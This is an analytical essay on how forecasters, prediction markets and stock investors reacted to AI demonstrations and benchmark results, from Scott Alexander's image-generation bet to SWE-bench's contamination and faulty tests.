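The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, blamed Google. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he wrote that the company had ignored scientists who asked to test Imagen and had given exclusive access to a friendly writer. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 242* that Google had no part in the mistake and that any fault was his. He had looked for someone to run the prompts, and a Google employee had run them exactly as he asked. Unless that account is wrong, this was not a staged demonstration.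 Google did refuse independent researchers the same access, and it is fair to criticize the company for that because it had hinted at progress on the problem.

Marcus also objected that five questions were very few, that ten tries at each was generous, and that Alexander had reported the best of several models. A benchmark called Winoground already had 1,600 items. In each, a system must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants around a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb around plants". People scored about 90% on it, but none of the models its makers had tested did much better than chance.

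This criticism doesn't undermine the bet's outcome, because the terms allowed ten tries and the choice of the best model. It is a good criticism of what Alexander wanted to infer from the bet. Independent raters can establish whether a picture shows a bell on a llama's tail, but their judgments still cover only five scenes. Alexander had claimed only "some evidence" that making models larger improves compositionality, and he conceded that Marcus had made sensible points about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

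### Ninety per cent

Metaculus question 14271, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), opened on 22 December 2022, three months after the retraction. It would resolve "yes" if a model won the bet during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community prediction was 90%, from 85 forecasters, but the question resolved "no".

Metaculus displays the 90% without a date. It is most likely the last forecast before the question closed on 31 December 2023, but when the crowd first got that high is unknown. From the first day, forecasters could see Imagen's pictures and Chen's harsh ratings of them. By the last day they also had DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had released that autumn, and its users could try the five prompts. Chen did not publish his ratings of DALL-E 3 until 8 January 2024, after forecasting had ended, so the crowd had to guess how the newest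 model would do in an independent test.

The figure may also represent fewer people than it seems to. If Metaculus weighted forecasts in 2023 as it does now, the eleven newest of the 85 carried about half the weight.

For the new test, Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, had five raters judge ten pictures per prompt from each of the two generators. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures passed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures and the farmer in two, but failed the other three prompts, so it passed one fewer than the three the bet required. Of the prompts it failed, it came closest on the fox. In one picture the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt took the supposed lipstick for a cherry or a tongue.

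Traders on the prediction markets were furious, and one asked "Are you kidding me?" Alexander later put the markets' estimate before the ruling at 62%, the same figure as in Zvi Mowshowitz's *2023 prediction evaluations*. Mowshowitz, the blogger who had weighed the Devin launch, had bet against a win on Manifold in February 2023, when he could sell at 71%. He agreed with Chen that Alexander had not yet won, because the raven was on the person's head instead of their shoulder. But he thought Chen was in practice judging whether people could reconstruct the prompt from the picture, which is a harder test than whether the picture fits the description. He advised, "Always know your judge." While waiting for the ruling, he made two pictures per prompt with DALL-E 3. One prompt clearly succeeded, one could go either way, one might work with more attempts, and two seemed hopeless. Ten minutes of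 similar testing would have brought a forecaster's estimate of a win well below 90%.

A single miss doesn't show that the crowd was overconfident, since one in ten events with a 90% forecast should fail to happen. It is modest evidence of overconfidence, because a crowd whose 90% forecasts came true only 60% of the time would miss four times as often. The question also attracts attention because the forecast was wrong, and forecasts on the other questions in the set did much better. It was one of 50 in a contest that Alexander ran for his readers, and about 3,300 people answered without looking at other forecasts or spending more than five minutes on each question. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that Metaculus's forecasts over the whole set would have beaten 99.5% of entrants, and Manifold's 89%.

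But that comparison used forecasts from January and February 2023, so it does not cover a figure from December. There is weak evidence that the contest's entrants were less confident than 90% at the start of the year. When Alexander listed the results that had surprised people most, he did not include the image bet. He named the price of Bitcoin, Starship's failure to reach orbit, how fast inflation fell and President Biden's low approval rating.

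### Five out of five

Alexander had expected DALL-E 3, the model that Chen judged a failure, to win the bet. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes Alexander's half-joking forecast from June 2022 that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 "in a year or two" and that it would solve all these problems. The model came out on schedule and solved two of the five prompts in Chen's test.

The next year's models did better. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* (December 2024), a reader tried the prompts on Google's Imagen 3 and found the results "fairly convincing", but called Chen "a very strict grader" who might object to the colour of the basketball. Alexander, who seems to have graded the same pictures, accepted three of the five. He rejected the other two because the raven was not in stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. Three was enough to win,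 but he had learned not to announce a win on his own authority. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation and got no answer.

On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander reported that it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This check was weaker than Surge's because Gwern was a single judge who knew the prompts. But the result was much stronger than the bet required. A generator that got each scene right half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time. Alexander wrote that in hindsight the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes correct by coincidence.

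Vitor conceded the bet but objected to how Alexander had handled it. Alexander had written that the two of them agreed to let robots stand in for people. Vitor said that Alexander had changed the terms, declared victory, withdrawn the declaration and declared victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted this account in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* and apologised. The change did not affect the outcome, since later generators would draw people, but it is another example of an interested party changing a test slightly in his own favour without noticing.

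In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that companies can patch any known failure with extra examples. He gave GPT-4o a new scene, a line of five characters that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered to bet on it.

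Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on fresh prompts of about the same difficulty. One reader on Astral Codex Ten had tried altered versions of Marcus's own examples from 2022, and ChatGPT drew a correct stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many mistakes with a woman writing left-handed and wearing a watch set to 3:20. These were one person's informal trials, and the reader wasn't certain which model had made the pictures. They are still evidence against the idea that the system had merely memorised five answers, though Marcus's line of characters is evidence that it hadn't mastered the task. When Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a key-carrying raven on its shoulder, GPT-4o could not get everything right. The most likely explanation is that it could keep track of a few relations but lost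 some of them as the list grew.

### Misled by the pictures, or too early

Alexander's 2022 mistake is the best-documented case here of someone being misled by striking pictures, and the blind guessing shows how it could happen to others. Forecasters in 2023 were vulnerable to the same mistake. DALL-E 3's pictures were so attractive that many people thought the bet was already won, and the traders' anger suggests that some of them believed they had seen three correct scenes.

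Manifold's prices fit this story poorly, though. If excitement about DALL-E 3 had driven the market, the price should have ended the year higher than it began, but it fell from about 71% in February to 62% before the ruling. It could have jumped and fallen back between those two readings. Mowshowitz's own bet also pushed the price down at the start, so the true change over the year may have been smaller. The comparable earlier figure for Metaculus is missing, so the same check isn't possible there. The two crowds ended about 28 points apart on almost the same question, with the same pictures available to both, which suggests disagreement about how Chen would mark the pictures more than shared enthusiasm.

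The crowd may instead have been right that a model would win the bet but wrong about when. GPT-4o won it seventeen months after the question closed, and by Alexander's marking Imagen 3 had met the conditions within twelve months. Chen, who had just ruled against DALL-E 3, was still confident that a model would win by 2025. On this evidence, poor timing explains the miss better than the influence of chosen pictures does, and a strict judge explains the rest. It was still a miss because the question had a deadline, and forecasters who are sure that something will happen soon still have to estimate how likely it is within the next twelve months.

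Under either reading, this is not a case of overweighting a staged demonstration, because forecasters did not have to rely on a company for evidence. Anyone with access to DALL-E 3 could have made the 50 pictures before the question closed and asked a friend who had not seen the prompts to describe them.

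## Share prices after AI demonstrations

Share prices show hour by hour how people with a lot of money at stake react to a launch, whereas a single enthusiast can shift a price on Manifold for weeks. The clearest case is Baidu, the Chinese search company, because investors saw a recorded demonstration of its chatbot one day and by the next had heard from people who had tried it.

### Ernie Bot

On 16 March 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, introduced Ernie Bot, a rival to ChatGPT. *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he showed it naming a company, writing a business newsletter and composing a poem, but only in slides and prerecorded material. A fund manager complained that "the demos did not look spontaneous". Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell as much as 10% during the day and closed 6.4% lower, a loss of about $3 billion.

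Esme Pau, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, told CNN that the recorded demonstration made investors doubt how robust Baidu's bot was (Toh, 2023, *Baidu stock rebounds after falling sharply in wake of ChatGPT-style bot demo*). She added that Baidu had published fewer measurable results than OpenAI had for GPT-4 that same week. These investors took the missing live demonstration as bad news, which is the recommended inference in disclosure theory, though many players in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game failed to make it.

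Baidu's shares rose 14.3% on Friday. Bloomberg's *Baidu Soars After ERNIE Gets Thumbs-Up From Analysts After Test-Run* (2023) attributes the rise to preliminary approval from brokerages, including Citigroup, that had tried the Ernie bot. These trials were run by outsiders but were small. Silicon UK's *Baidu Shares Rise On Positive Ernie AI Reviews* reports that Bank of America's analysts were satisfied after trying "a few tasks", such as giving advice and generating pictures.

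Part of Friday's rise in Baidu's Hong Kong shares was probably catching up with New York, where the shares gained 3.8% on Thursday. The previous New York close came before Li's presentation, so investors there valued Baidu more highly after the presentation than before it. That timing doesn't quite fit the idea that investors underrated the bot until they saw the trials. Baidu also had other good news. It reported that more than 30,000 businesses had signed up within two hours to test the bot, and on Friday it announced permission to run fully driverless taxis in Beijing. In Hong Kong, the shares ended the week about 7% above Wednesday's close, which is more than correcting Thursday's mistake would explain.

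The trials also did not show that Ernie was as good as its American rivals. *Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot* (Baptista and Xue, 2023) quotes a popular technology blogger who found "a definite gap" between Ernie and Microsoft's Bing, though not an enormous one. One analyst still recommended Baidu as the best bet in a Chinese AI market that is partly closed off from the rest of the world. A company can make money there without having the world's best chatbot, so investors could be pleased anyway. In February, Baidu's shares had risen almost 15% on the news that it would soon launch a ChatGPT rival, before anyone outside the company had seen the chatbot work.

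### Bard's mistake and Gemini's video

RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% during one day in February 2023 and that the company lost $100 billion in value. Google had advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a short clip in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

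Bard's wrong answer about astronomy may not have been the only reason Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value. The day before, Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT built in, which the public could already use. Google's presentation came just after Reuters had pointed out the mistake, and Google didn't explain when or how Bard would become part of its search engine. Google was only starting to give Bard to selected testers that week, so outsiders had little besides the promotional clip to judge it by. The error was better evidence about Google, which had chosen the example itself and hadn't checked it, than about Bard, since all chatbots of the time made errors.

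Alphabet's shares did not recover quickly. They dropped to $89 and were above $100 again by 27 March, according to The Motley Fool's *Alphabet stock is back above $100. Should I buy?* (2023). In May, they gained 12% in about a week after Google showed new AI tools at its developer conference. According to Fortune (2023), that rise was worth $160 billion, enough to erase Alphabet's lag behind companies such as Apple.

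Google's Gemini video, which appeared to show a live conversation but was made from still pictures and typed prompts, came out on 6 December. The next day Alphabet rose 5.3%, its biggest one-day gain since July, and added more than $87 billion in value, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position* (2023). Olson's column about the video appeared that same day, as did TechCrunch's article, according to Climateer Investing's repost, *Google’s best Gemini demo was faked* (2023). The day's gain therefore covers the market's reaction to both the launch and the first reports of how the video was made.

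Lahiri (2023) writes in *What's Going On With Google Parent Alphabet Stock Friday?* that the shares were trading lower on 8 December after the reports, but doesn't give the size of the fall. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because investors had also learned Gemini's benchmark scores on 6 December, and Bloomberg attributes the rally to relief about Google's position against its competitors. Investors who bought for that reason had no need to sell when they learned that the cups and the rubber duck were photographs.

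### Games and freight in 2026

In early 2026, new AI products hurt the share prices of other companies. On 29 January, Google released Project Genie, which turns a written prompt or a picture into a virtual world that the user can explore. Videogame shares fell sharply the following afternoon (Kachwala, 2026, *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*). By the close, Take-Two, which publishes *Grand Theft Auto*, had lost 7.9% and the gaming platform Roblox 13.2% (Peters, *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*). Unity, which makes software for building games, fell the most, by 24.2%.

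Unlike Ernie's first audience, outsiders could test Genie immediately if they lived in the United States and paid $125 a month for Google's AI Ultra plan. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* describes analysts and games executives trying to calm investors, who were still selling weeks later. The lack of a quick reversal doesn't prove that the first reaction was right, because nobody will know for years how much money AI-made worlds will take from games companies.

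In a press release on 12 February, Algorhythm Holdings, which had sold karaoke machines until the previous August, said its SemiCab software had helped customers increase freight volumes by 300–400% without a matching increase in staff. Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026) reports that an index of American trucking shares fell 6.6% that day and that CH Robinson, a large freight broker, lost 15%. In Europe, DSV fell 11% and Kuehne + Nagel 13%, according to SupplyChainBrain's article of the same title.

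Investors elsewhere had no product they could test. Lincoln International's *AI in Transport & Logistics* (2026) explains that the results came from selected customers in India, and cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that transport companies lost about $17 billion in value that day. Those customers may well have been happy, but reporting only the gains of selected customers is cherry-picking, much like showing only selected clips.

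Investors were more likely selling because they feared AI in general than because they expected Algorhythm's program to take over the freight business. If they had expected that, they would have paid far more for Algorhythm. Its shares rose about 30%, which took the company's value to about $6 million, according to Awesome Capital's *Trucking stocks skid as AI worries weigh* (2026). That is a gain of roughly $1.4 million, so other companies lost about $12,000 for every dollar that Algorhythm gained. New plug-ins for Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent had already frightened holders of software shares the week before, and two drug distributors, McKesson and Cardinal Health, also fell about 4% on the day of the press release.

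CH Robinson's shares fell as much as 24% that Thursday, according to Tiger Brokers' *AI Anxiety Spreads to Freight Sector as $6 Million Firm Topples Giants*. They recovered more than a third of that loss before the market closed, so some investors had evidently decided within hours that the selling had gone too far.

### What a price measures

A share's price depends on what the company is expected to earn, so a launch can move the price without changing anyone's opinion of what the AI system can do.

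To estimate the change in belief that a fall like CH Robinson's might involve, suppose a freight broker's shares are worth $100 if AI tools do not affect its business and $40 if they undercut it. An investor who gives undercutting a 10% chance values a share at $94. To value it 15% lower, she would have to raise that chance to about a third, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. That is nearly the ratio a viewer should assign to a clip known to be a system's only attempt, and it is high for a press release about unnamed customers. But she may have sold without changing her mind about AI by that much, either because she expected other people to sell or because the news made her think for the first time about a risk she could have seen a year earlier.

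Investors reacted differently to two Chinese models that both came close to the best systems of their day. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1, from January 2025, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026. R1 was very cheap to use, and DeepSeek reported unusually low training costs. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies buy, fell 17% in the days when investors absorbed this news. Kimi K3 cost about as much as other leading models, and Nvidia fell 4.6%. The largest losses that time were at two other Chinese model makers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%), which had gained a strong competitor.

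DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after figures on its use and outsiders' analyses had circulated. This fits the idea that investors wait for independent evidence, though Taboga warns that earnings reports and other news fell in both periods and that his figures don't isolate the effect of either model. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected weaker demand for chips could have lost money even if they judged DeepSeek's abilities correctly, because demand didn't weaken. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

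The makers of a technology may also fail to keep the profits from it. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, points out that companies controlling factories or distribution may take them instead. He calculates the revenue OpenAI would need to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If investors want a 15% annual return and the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash, it needs $1.3 trillion of revenue in the tenth year. If they want 10% and it keeps 40%, it needs $347 billion. Because the same price fits such different futures, nobody can infer from it what investors believe OpenAI's systems will be able to do.

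### Averaging over many launches

Economists deal with unrelated news by running event studies. They measure how far prices moved around many similar events, subtract the movement they would have expected without the event, and average the rest, so that news of a driverless-taxi permit on one launch day has less effect on the result.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. They then compared the shares of the most and least exposed companies over five days around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, instead studied the yields of US government bonds, because bond payments are fixed and don't depend on any company's profits. A bond's yield is the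 annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the bond study with more open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Study | Releases | What it measures | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues | 29 from leading laboratories | Exposed shares compared with unexposed ones | 1.7% gain, or 0.9% after allowing for other known influences on returns |
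| Andrews and Farboodi | 30, all closed | Long-term US government bond yields | Fall of just over 0.1 percentage points at some maturities |
| Björkegren | 24 closed | The same | Fall of about 0.1 points |
| Björkegren | 23 open-weight | The same | Rise of about 0.1 points |

Only part of the gain in exposed shares reflects news about launches. These shares beat the others by 0.34% a week even when no leading laboratory released anything, so about a fifth of the 1.7% would probably have come in an ordinary week. The response to 36 less advanced releases was weaker. Borri and colleagues also cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), who found that exposed companies gained about 5% relative to others after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. This is the largest of these estimates, and it comes from a launch that needed no staging because anyone could try ChatGPT from the first day.

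Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. They were still lower about six weeks later, so there was no sign of the quick reversal that overweighting would produce. The evidence is fragile, though. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time over fifteen trading days either side of a release, but 13% of the time over thirty. Björkegren found no clear difference based on which way the Metaculus date had moved.

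The meaning of the fall in yields is also unclear. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, which should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi suggest several possible explanations for the fall, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who put them into safe bonds. Björkegren adds up the effects in an early version of their study and gets a fall of 1.5 percentage points from the 2023 and 2024 releases alone. Long-term yields averaged about 4.25% in those years, and he calls the size of the fall a puzzle. When he pools open and closed models, the effect is roughly zero, and his results for technology shares are too noisy to support a conclusion.

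A launch can also attract a lot of trading without changing prices much. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines 31 companies around news about Anthropic's AI agents on 24 February 2026. It reports that trading roughly doubled in the shares of eight suppliers of older business services, whose work the agents might replace, but that their prices barely changed on average. Trading also doubled in the seven comparison companies.

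The research closest to a test of overweighting looks at what companies say about AI in general. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2025) that AI talk raises returns around earnings announcements, but that only companies with real AI activity gain over the following 180 trading days. The paper calls this a short-run premium followed by a reversal, but it is a reversal only if the shares of companies that just talked about AI fell back. If those shares merely stopped gaining, they kept the premium. The later gains of companies with real activity suggest that investors made a different mistake and gave that activity too little weight at first.

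None of these studies separates staged demonstrations from launches that outsiders could test, and doing so would require a large sample. A share that typically moves 2% a day will move about 9% over twenty trading days for reasons unrelated to the launch, so detecting an average reversal of two percentage points over that period would require about 80 staged launches by listed companies. Subtracting the overall market's movement would reduce that number somewhat, but the 29 releases, staged or not, that Borri and colleagues studied would probably still be too few.

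## How reliable benchmarks and independent tests have been

Benchmarks, like demonstrations, have misled forecasters. Scores have sometimes risen much faster than almost anyone expected, and a published score can mean less than it seems to. This matters because people who say crowds overweight demonstrations are assuming that the crowds had a better guide, usually a benchmark or an outside test.

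### Forecasting the scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history.

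*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the crowd predicted the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU the crowd predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the crowd's probability distributions, so the forecasters were also far too confident. They did better on two video and image benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress on one and slightly overestimating it on the other.

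The MATH miss was large partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have been slightly too high. Hypermind also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would pass 50.3% even by 2026.

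Metaculus did well the following year. In July 2022, just after Minerva appeared, its forecasters predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both fell within the range the crowd considered likely. Steinhardt, who also made forecasts, judged that the crowd had slightly beaten him. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information and still badly underestimated MMLU. Two questions are too few to rank the platforms, but they show that a Metaculus crowd can adjust quickly to a surprising test result.

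A 2022 tournament with 169 participants gives a longer record. Some participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the MATH result that occurred and 7.2% to the MMLU result, while experts gave 21.4% and 25%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

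These misses are closer to one mistake than to several, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused them all. The tournament also compared its participants with a simple program that extended existing trends. Over 38 questions, many about energy or weapons, neither individual forecasters nor their combined forecasts beat the program.

Most of the errors about AI were underestimates, so a forecaster in 2022 who raised her estimates after an impressive launch usually made them more accurate, even if the launch gave her poor reasons for doing so. She could not have learned from a video to expect 50% on MATH rather than 20%. Still, a crowd whose forecasts look too high given a benchmark's current score may be closer to next year's score than a crowd that ignores launches.

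### Eighty per cent on SWE-bench

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Devin* (18 March 2024), a post assessing Cognition's launch of Devin, prompted two forecasts about SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Devin had scored 13.86%. One reader bet that some agent would reach 80% within six months, and he lost and paid. He later wrote that anyone who bets on a benchmark should understand it deeply instead of going on "vibes", and that SWE-bench was so broken he had probably never had a chance.

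About a month before the bet ended, another reader fitted a polynomial curve to the scores against model release dates. The curve reached 80% by November 2025, though the reader called the method very naive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* reports that the model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and was the first to pass 80%.

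The forecast was right to the month, but on a different test from the one in the bet. SWE-bench Verified did not exist when Devin launched. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company published the new version in August 2024 because some of the original problems were impossible. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Removing impossible problems raises scores, so 80% is easier to reach on the new version.

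Luck also played a part. A polynomial fitted to a few points can swing wildly beyond them, and one more score or a different degree of curve could have moved the predicted date by a year. People made many forecasts about AI in comment threads in 2024, and this one gets attention because it came true. The six-month bet is better evidence because it missed by so much. At the end of 2024, the best score was 55% even on the easier version, and OpenAI's o3 then raised it to 71.7%.

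People who had watched that jump expected too much progress in 2025. Around the turn of the year, 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience of AI, answered a survey about five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
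|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

Overall, this is a good record. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The respondents were not a cautious group, since half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Yet they also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

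Other forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would become more like Devin and score 85% by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the scenario. On a cash version of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, which the site appears to have closed early in February 2025, traders gave a 58% chance to a year-end score of 85% or more, but there were only 15 of them. Metaculus shows a final estimate of 81.8 for the same question, but it probably dates from late in the year, when little remained to predict.

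Some survey respondents had good reasons for their high forecasts. Companies were tuning their models for SWE-bench Verified, and benchmark scores tend to climb fast once they leave the bottom of the scale. One trader on Manifold thought scores would pass 90% if about 3% of the problems were faulty, but stay below 90% if about 7% were. The share of faulty problems turned out to be disputed.

### Choosing how to count

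A benchmark counts every attempt, but the score depends on what counts as an attempt. When Google launched Gemini, it announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90% on MMLU and was the first model to beat human experts, who scored 89.8%. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, gives scores for two ways of asking the questions.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned answers, then the consensus if there is one | 90.04% | 87.29% |
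| One answer after five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

On a 2024 web page presenting Gemini, Google compared the model's score of 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% and noted in a footnote that the earlier evaluations had used different prompting. The comparison uses the higher of Gemini's two scores and the lower of GPT-4's. Gemini's lead falls from 3.6 points to 2.75 if both models use the consensus method, and GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points if both give one answer. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Google had left the unfavourable figures out of its presentation.

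The consensus method isn't cherry-picking in itself, because the model never sees the correct answers and anyone willing to pay for 32 answers can use it. The problem is comparing one model's score from an expensive method with another's from a cheap one. The Decoder reported that Microsoft replied the following week with a more elaborate method for GPT-4, which then scored 90.10%. GPT-4 had taken the lead even though OpenAI had not released a new model, so a difference of a few points was poor evidence of which system was better.

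Forecasters could find all this in the technical report, but the details were easy to get wrong. In a Manifold market with about ten traders, *Did Google intentionally announce Gemini Ultra in a state barely outperforming GPT-4*, the caveat appeared as a comparison between 32 answers and eight. The relevant comparison was between 32 answers and one. Google had used eight answers for the smaller Gemini Pro.

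Picking the best of *k* attempts can also raise a benchmark score. In May 2025, OpenAI's codex-1 scored 83.86% on SWE-bench Verified when it was given eight attempts at each problem and credited if any of them worked. The forecast of 85% in *AI 2027* was nearly right by that measure, but more than ten points too high by the single-attempt measure. The single-attempt score better indicates how well the model would do unsupervised work, because a programmer without the hidden tests wouldn't know which of the eight attempts to keep.

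A developer can also test several models and publicize only the best score. On LMArena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed chatbots' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised the second-place score of an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of about ten points, the highest-scoring one would look about twenty points better than it was, even with every vote counted.

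### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Companies train language models on text from the web, where benchmark questions and their answers often appear. When Google trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model's score reached 96.0%. Google reported only the 87.8% it scored without the extra training, although GPT-4's published score was 95.3%. (The two Gemini scores were also obtained with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.) Google left out another benchmark after finding signs that it had leaked into the training data. These choices were more scrupulous than its treatment of MMLU, but few readers would have learned of them, because the explanation is beneath a large table.

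Leaks eventually contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other companies to do the same. It had asked GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems, and all three could reproduce details of some of them or their official solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change a programmer had made. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that had passed 80%, recalled a programmer's comment word for word.

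OpenAI also found faults in the tests. Its engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them to be seriously flawed. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Others checked for fixes that the description did not mention. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the problem described only one of them.

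Those 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no system could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which would explain why progress slowed near 80% and why the survey's median of 88% was too high. But Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so some of the flawed ones must have been solved. Models may have solved them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes of the program it was repairing.

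Epoch AI disagreed about how bad the tests were. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and doubted that they had held scores down to 80%, though it now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI had a commercial reason to dismiss a benchmark on which a rival held the record, but it also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can check its engineers' examples. Nobody has measured whether faulty tests lower scores more than leaked answers raise them.

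OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from it, which found that many tests were too lenient. In one problem, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so code that required an address could pass. The earlier benchmark's tests had rejected correct code, so a forecaster who switched to SWE-bench Pro would have replaced one kind of grading error with another.

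### What outsiders add

The most useful check on SWE-bench Verified came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR examined whether the people who maintain the software would accept AI-written code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three popular programs reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models. They reviewed the fixes much as they would in ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

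The maintainers would have accepted a little over a third of the 265 AI fixes that had passed the automated tests. They would also have accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted. Maintainers evidently differ in taste, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and adjusted the AI figures accordingly. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's.

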